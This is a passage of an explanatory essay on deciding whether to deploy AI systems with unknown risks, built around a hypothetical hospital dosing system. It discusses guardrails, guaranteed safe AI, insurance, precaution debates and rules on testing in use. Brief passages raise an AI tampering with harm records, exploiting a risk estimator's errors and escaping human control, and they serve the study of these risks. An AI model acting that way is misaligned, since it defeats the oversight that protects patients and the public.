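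The guardrail was tested in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and "explodes" if its reward exceeds a threshold. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With a large α, the agent exploded often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that used the average risk, so the method with the guarantee had no clear advantage in this game.

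A limit on the risk of each action also allows harm to add up. In the game, an agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would explode 93% of the time. If the hospital group accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 for every dose, it could seriously harm 1,000 patients a year without breaking its rule. It would therefore also need a limit on total harm.

The most important assumption is again that the true theory is one of those considered. If the dose is dangerous for a reason that appears in none of the three theories, the bound of 1 in 10 is not guaranteed to hold. The set of theories can be very large, but a larger set makes the bound harder to compute. It also makes the bound more cautious, because each theory starts with less probability.

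The guardrail also needs evidence about harm, which an AI system could tamper with. As long as staff record harm correctly, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action leads to a record of harm" fit the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. It could then block a first attempt at tampering if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

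### Guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail is one part of a larger programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee requires three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

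The hospital group could already obtain a narrow guarantee of this kind. The specification could be that no order exceeds the drug's maximum dose. The world model would then only have to describe the ordering software, and engineers can prove properties of simple software. But a patient with failing kidneys may need a tenth of the usual maximum, so an order within the limit could still be an overdose.

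A guarantee about patients' health requires a world model that includes how bodies respond to drugs and what nurses do when an order looks odd. Like a simulation, the model may leave out something important, such as the effect of grapefruit juice on some drugs, and the proof would not reveal the omission. Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses therefore applies here too.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model doesn't have to be complete, as long as it covers the effects that matter for the specification and errs on the side of caution where feasible. For example, the model could assume that the level of a drug in the blood may reach three times the predicted value for any reason. This would cover the effect of grapefruit juice without naming it. However, the system could then prescribe at most a third of the dose that would otherwise count as safe, which may be too little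 to treat many patients. Whether the programme can work for a task like dosing depends largely on whether anyone can build a model that is cautious enough to be correct but still precise enough to allow effective doses.

The specification has a similar problem because the verifier will miss any harm that nobody wrote into it, just as OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o missed flattery. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing specifications in ordinary language and treating their meaning as uncertain, so that the system considers a cautious reading. This would help with vague wording but not with a harm that no reading covers.

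Progress so far has been mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues, who work on the verifier, write that whether and how the programme can succeed is still an open question. They list six unsolved problems, including how to compute the probabilities of theories efficiently and how to keep the bound from being far too cautious. Another is that a neural network would have to estimate the risks, and the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. Better tools for writing proofs would speed up the verifier but would not solve these problems.

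### What insurers exclude

If the dosing system harms patients despite all this, the hospital group will want its insurer to pay. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). This default coverage is now ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard wording for most American liability insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these clauses, two of which exclude bodily injury.

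Some insurers want to go further. CSIS reports that W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone would be enough to rule out coverage. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Insurers may not use all these exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh, who warned that broad exclusions would cause "real confusion" and said there had been very few claims so far.

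Estimates of how much AI risk insurers still cover vary widely. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight ordinary kinds of business insurance. It marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded, although some ordinary policies could still cover bodily injury from defective AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found claimed coverage in 53% of the combinations on which insurers had taken a public position. The figures probably differ mainly because the paper included special AI policies. It also relied on public descriptions, including advertising, and warns that a study of actual contracts would find much less coverage.

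The special policies have low limits. According to CSIS, Armilla covers each customer for up to $25 million and AIUC for up to $50 million. OpenAI could reportedly get only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Developers also limit their own liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap it at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hospital group paid $2 million a year for a dosing system on such terms, it could recover at most $2 million from the developer, even if a fault led to claims of $500 million.

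These caps let insurers and developers limit their exposure without predicting what will go wrong, much as the hospital group does when it caps the number of patients. But a cap on payments only moves the cost to the group or the patients, without reducing the harm to patients.

### Why correlated losses are hard to price

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, totaling $100 million, and the number will hardly ever exceed 130. Premiums of $13,000 per customer will therefore cover the claims in almost every year.

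Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that affects them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. At the same premiums, the insurer would need 77 years to collect that much. It also can't check the 1% figure against its own records, because it would probably go fifty years without a claim.

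A correlation of only 0.01 between customers' claims raises the typical yearly variation from about 10 claims to about 100. Insurers normally reduce this kind of variation by adding customers, but that hardly helps if the new customers depend on the same model.

The Decoder's *major insurers seek to exclude ai related risks from corporate policies* reports a similar view from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. Leung and colleagues found no public product that protects insurers against such a build-up of claims across their customers. They consider this build-up the only truly new problem for insurers among the 55 AI threats they studied.

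Independent failures are much easier to insure. According to CSIS, Munich Re has sold a policy since 2018 that pays out when a customer's AI model falls below an agreed accuracy. This risk is calculable because the insurer can test the model before selling the policy and estimate how often it will fall short.

Governments have taken over the top layer of some correlated losses. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and CSIS proposes a similar arrangement for AI. But it notes that the roughly one hundred American commercial reactors are all in known places and under one regulator, while thousands of companies in every industry may be using the same AI model.

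Insurance could also make AI systems safer if insurers demanded precautions in return for cover, as fire insurers did with building codes. But CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers covering computer break-ins competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on good security. AI insurers also often can't see which systems their customers use or how. An insurer that could check might require the hospital group to cap its daily cases and rehearse its fallback, which would limit both the harm to patients and the insurer's losses.

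## When a trial with unknown risks is justified

With caps, a fallback and insurance, the hospital group still has to decide whether to run a large trial. Much of the current debate over such AI decisions repeats the disputes over nuclear power in the 1970s.

### Learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky held that people become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) rejected the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers have to build them to learn how to make later ones better.

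Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, the capacity to recover from unexpected harm. He thought society should guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms, and keep enough money and variety in reserve to deal with the rest as they occur. Trying to rule out every conceivable harm uses up those reserves. His later book, *Searching for Safety* (1988), accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argues that resilience is usually the better strategy.

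OpenAI defended "iterative deployment" on similar grounds in 2023, arguing that releasing less powerful systems first gives society time to adapt and leaves fewer situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

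An essay published by AEI, an American think tank, applies another of Wildavsky's principles to AI, that safety and danger coexist in the same objects and practices. A higher dose recommended by the dosing system may cure one patient but damage another's kidneys, so the group can't simply forbid the dangerous recommendations and keep the rest.

Learning from error works only if somebody notices the error and can still correct it. A hospital learns nothing from deaths caused by an AI's recommendations if it attributes them to a bad winter. Wildavsky also conceded that pioneers suffer the harms of premature development. This is easier to accept when the pioneers are volunteers than when they are patients who happened to fall ill in the first year of the trial.

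### When no benefit is enough

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however attractive the prize. When the stakes are that high, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to predictions of disaster than of success.

Taleb, Read and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They define *ruin* as a loss that a system cannot recover from, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. A small risk of ruin may look reasonable once, but people who accept it once have the same reason to accept it again. If each risk is independent and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the probability of ruin is 63% after 10,000 risks and 95% after 30,000. Taleb and colleagues also treat the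 harm from global ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any probability of it above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite benefit.

This last step also counts against refusing a new technology, because refusal may carry a tiny chance of ruin too, for example if the technology would have helped to stop a terrible pandemic. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, such as those from natural variations that the Earth has survived trillions of times. But then the conclusion depends mostly on which risks count as genuine. They count the risk from genetically modified crops as genuine because the crops can breed with wild plants and nobody can recall the genes. That is a good reason to think a mistake could spread and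 be irreversible, but it doesn't show that the mistake would be ruinous.

Their principle is narrower than its reputation suggests, since they would apply it only to harm that is both systemic and irreversible and would weigh costs and benefits in all other cases. They accept nuclear power in small amounts because an accident would be local and people have studied the risks extensively, but they would apply the principle to nuclear power in large amounts. Wildavsky would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply.

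The two views are fairly close on the hospital group's trial. A dosing error could kill many patients, but it would not end medicine or society, so even Taleb and colleagues' rule would probably allow the decision to be made by cost-benefit analysis. The case is less clear for advice on antibiotics, because resistant bacteria spread. The views differ much more on AI systems that might escape human control.

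### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Development is irreversible, while an area preserved this year can still be developed next year, when people may know more about its value. They showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of that later choice against developing now. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

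Suppose releasing the dosing system to every patient at once would save 40 more lives than a one-year staged release, because more patients would get better treatment sooner. But with probability p, the system has a hidden flaw that would kill 1,000 patients if it reached everybody. If the staged release always reveals the flaw before it does much damage, staging prevents 1,000 × p deaths on average. Immediate release is better only if that number is less than 40, so p must be below 4%. If staging reveals the flaw only half the time, it prevents 500 × p deaths on average, and the threshold rises to 8%.

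In general, immediate release is better if

p < B / (d · L)

where B is the number of lives that immediate release saves, d is the probability that staging finds the flaw in time, and L is the number of lives lost if it doesn't. With B = 40, the thresholds are:

| Lives lost to an undetected flaw | Staging always finds it | Finds it half the time | Finds it one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 80% | Immediate release is always better |
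| 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 0.008% | 0.04% |

Both sides of the older dispute can accept this formula. Wildavsky objects to waiting without a trial. If the group postpones the release for a year and gives the system to nobody, it may learn very little, so d is small and the 40 lives are lost for almost no benefit. Taleb and colleagues' objection concerns L. If the loss is infinite, no p above zero is low enough to justify immediate release. Staging doesn't help either, because any chance of missing the flaw leaves an infinite expected loss, so only refusal is acceptable.

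The decision to run a trial therefore depends mainly on whether there is a first step small enough that people can recover from its worst outcome, yet large enough that they learn something about the next step. Such a step usually exists for the dosing system, but it may not exist when a harm appears only at full scale or when a system could do irreversible damage on its first day of use.

### When nobody knows the probability

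The group can't estimate p from its trial results as it does a harm rate, because p is the chance that this one system has a serious flaw. Evidence for a low p would have to come from other systems. By the rule of three, the group would need about 75 comparable systems, all without a serious flaw, to show with 95% confidence that p is below 4%. Few hospitals, or even countries, have introduced that many dosing systems.

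Suppose the group's experts can say only that p is between 1% and 10%, and that staging would always find the flaw. At 1%, immediate release saves 30 more lives on average than staging. At 10%, it saves 60 fewer. If both figures seem equally likely, the average is 5.5% and staging saves 15 more lives, so the group can decide without knowing the exact value. A group that distrusts this average could compare how many lives each choice might lose if it were the wrong one. Within the experts' range, staging would lose at most 30 more lives on average than immediate release, while immediate release could lose up to 60 more than staging.

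This argument for caution depends on the range chosen for p. If the experts put p between 0.1% and 5%, the largest expected loss would be 39 lives from staging and 10 from immediate release. Someone therefore has to defend a range, even a wide one, before we can tell which choice is cautious.

The group also has more than two options. Suppose p is 5%, the first month of a staged release would reveal 60% of such flaws, and the remaining eleven months would reveal the rest. If the 40 lives are spread evenly over the year, staging for one month would lose about 3 of them.

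| Plan | Expected lives lost to delay | Expected lives lost to the flaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| One month of staging, then full release | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| A full year of staging | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The one-month plan is clearly the best. If no flaw appears in the first month, the chance that one is still hidden falls from 5% to about 2%, and waiting another eleven months would lose more lives than it would be expected to save. But if the flaw causes a kidney disease that takes three years to appear, neither a month nor a year of staging would find it. The group would lose 40 lives to the delay and learn nothing about the danger that worried it.

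### Hard to foresee, then hard to change

A trial loses its option value if the group can no longer act on what it learns. This is the second half of David Collingridge's dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his example, people could still have easily changed the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, cities depended on cars.

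According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and groups that want it to continue form around it and obstruct control. After five years, the hospital group may likewise employ fewer doctors who can choose doses unaided, and managers may have spent the savings. Discovering harm then would be less useful than discovering it early, even if the evidence were equally good.

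In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, engineers who introduce a technology are conducting a genuine experiment only if somebody monitors its effects and can, at least in principle, end the experiment. A hospital that has no doctors left to take over from the AI does not meet this condition, even if it calls the release a trial.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that remain easy to change. For instance, the group could pay extra for a system that it can replace within a week, even if a more tightly integrated one gives slightly better doses. How much extra is worth paying depends on how likely the group is to need to replace the system, which again nobody knows very precisely.

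### Questions that science cannot settle

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term *trans-scientific* for questions that can be stated in scientific terms but that science can't answer. One of his examples is whether a yearly radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the limit then in force, raises the mutation rate in mice. Extrapolating from high doses suggests an increase of half a percent. Detecting an increase that small directly, with 95% confidence, would require about 8 billion mice.

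The probability of a catastrophic reactor accident was another example. Engineers had calculated figures of about 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, but they couldn't prove that they had identified every way a reactor might fail. Nobody could check the result by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, either. The hospital group faces the same difficulty with a rare flaw that would harm all its patients at once.

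Some of these questions become answerable as experiments get cheaper. OpenAI can replay a million conversations, and driverless cars have now covered distances that looked impractical in 2016. However, cheaper testing doesn't help with questions about what is valuable, which Weinberg also called trans-scientific. The group cannot determine by experiment whether 40 patients who would certainly benefit this year matter more than a 4% chance of 1,000 deaths.

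Weinberg recommended answering the scientific questions first, by the usual methods of science, and taking the rest to a public procedure. He favoured settling disputed facts in hearings where opposing experts question each other before a board, but thought decisions about disputed values had to be political. He also reported the objection that members of the public are usually less well informed at such hearings than the company applying for a licence. This is an even bigger problem with AI, because the developer often holds most of the test data.

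### Consent and fairness

In medical research, patients normally decide for themselves whether to take part. Van de Poel argues that individual consent isn't enough for new technologies, for three reasons. Organisers often can't identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if they could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefit to others. And nobody can fully inform people about harms that are still unknown.

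He proposes sixteen conditions instead. Seven concern avoiding harm, including trying other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first, scaling up gradually and being willing to stop. Two concern benefit and responsibility. Four replace individual consent with requirements that people know about the experiment, a democratically legitimate body approves it, and participants can influence it and withdraw. The last three require extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of benefits and hazards, and reversal of harm or, where that is impossible, compensation.

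The hospital group can meet many of these conditions. It can test the system on old records and in shadow operation, tell patients that an AI system proposes their doses, and let them ask for a doctor to decide instead. But a right to withdraw protects only people who know they are taking part. In the navigation example, residents of the side street get the traffic whether or not they use the app. Only a public body could plausibly agree on their behalf, and it might accept harm to them for the benefit of the majority, which is why van de Poel adds the conditions on fairness.

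Excluding vulnerable people from a trial can also leave them worse off later. If the group leaves out patients with kidney disease, the system can't harm them during the trial. But once the group releases the system to everyone, these patients will be in the most danger, and the group will have the least evidence about how the system affects them. The group could have doctors keep setting these patients' doses until it has run a separate, closely monitored trial for them, although this would also delay any benefit to them.

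Staff are also subjects of the experiment. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. A nurse may find it much harder than a patient to refuse a system the employer has bought.

Van de Poel's conditions are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not a checklist. He asks only whether it is reasonable to expect social benefits, because nobody yet knows enough to calculate a ratio of risks to benefits. His framework can therefore help the group design a fair trial, but it doesn't replace the comparison of 40 lives with 1,000.

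### Current rules for testing in use

European law already treats some tests of AI as experiments on people. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, such as software that selects job applicants or ranks emergency patients. A national authority must first approve the developer's test plan, though in some countries approval is automatic if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. A test may last six months and can be extended once for up to six more.

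The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's recommendations. A hospital can't reverse an overdose the way an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant. Medical systems such as the dosing software mostly fall under separate European rules on clinical investigations, so the group would probably follow those instead.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its provisions, including those on real-world testing. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main duties for this class of high-risk systems until December 2027. The delay gives developers more time to prepare, but it also lets more systems become established before the full duties apply, which is the danger Collingridge described.

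The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses a different problem, which is that developers keep changing their systems after approval. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits regular retraining on data from new patients, but testing each update on only a few thousand cases cannot rule out a rare harm.

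California's motor vehicle department issues a sequence of permits for driverless cars, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. It can suspend any of them, and it used this power against the company Cruise in October 2023. A car with a human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later estimated that, without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so extending the tests by an ordinary amount would probably not have revealed the fault.

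The permits let the state stop the cars within weeks of the crash, but the department also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging. A rule that lets regulators stop a trial depends on the information they get from the company running it. The pedestrian had also never agreed to take part and had no way to withdraw.

### A waiting period before developers use their own models

These rules mostly apply when a system reaches the public, but AI developers use new models in their own research well before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that internal use could pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model could be unsafe because someone might steal it. A model that helps build its successor could also speed up the development of systems that people understand less well.

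*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed a fixed waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint that identifies one exact version of a model, and for a set number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The period could start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those in long tasks or among many cooperating models, take longer to appear. An auditor could allow earlier use of one version in an emergency, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

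The proposal lets the developer keep training the model during the wait. Annawang argues that blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Allowing training makes the wait less of a burden, but a more capable version may then be nearly finished by the time testers have understood the last one.

Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests a delay can be productive,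 though the count is weak evidence unless we know how serious the issues were.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because developers can change it by how they build and test their systems. In the worked example, time spent on safety would then lower p as well as reveal whether a flaw exists. He also calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Someone who shares Jonas's view could reply that a race doesn't make it permissible to gamble with humanity's survival, but that reply is much stronger if refusing would prevent the gamble.

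Fourteen days is a short time for testing. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Fourteen calendar days contain only 10 business days. The same source reports that METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its 2025 release, apparently the longest documented access among recent models at the time, and spent about three weeks actively evaluating it. Developers can start testing earlier versions during training, so testing need not be limited to the 14 days, but the final version may behave differently.

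A waiting period may also delay AI development by far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped to gain by slowing it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added a waiting period to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from one forecasting model and could be well off, but the explanation is plausible. The stronger reason for a short wait is that testers might find something dangerous before thousands of employees and automated agents rely on the new AI model.

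Delaying only the public release could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use, because otherwise the company keeps advancing with a model that outsiders can't examine. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would bar companies from using unreleased models in their own research. Outsiders could then see what the companies are working with, and the gap between public and internal systems would shrink. But a company that wanted to use a new model in its research would also have a strong reason to release it early.
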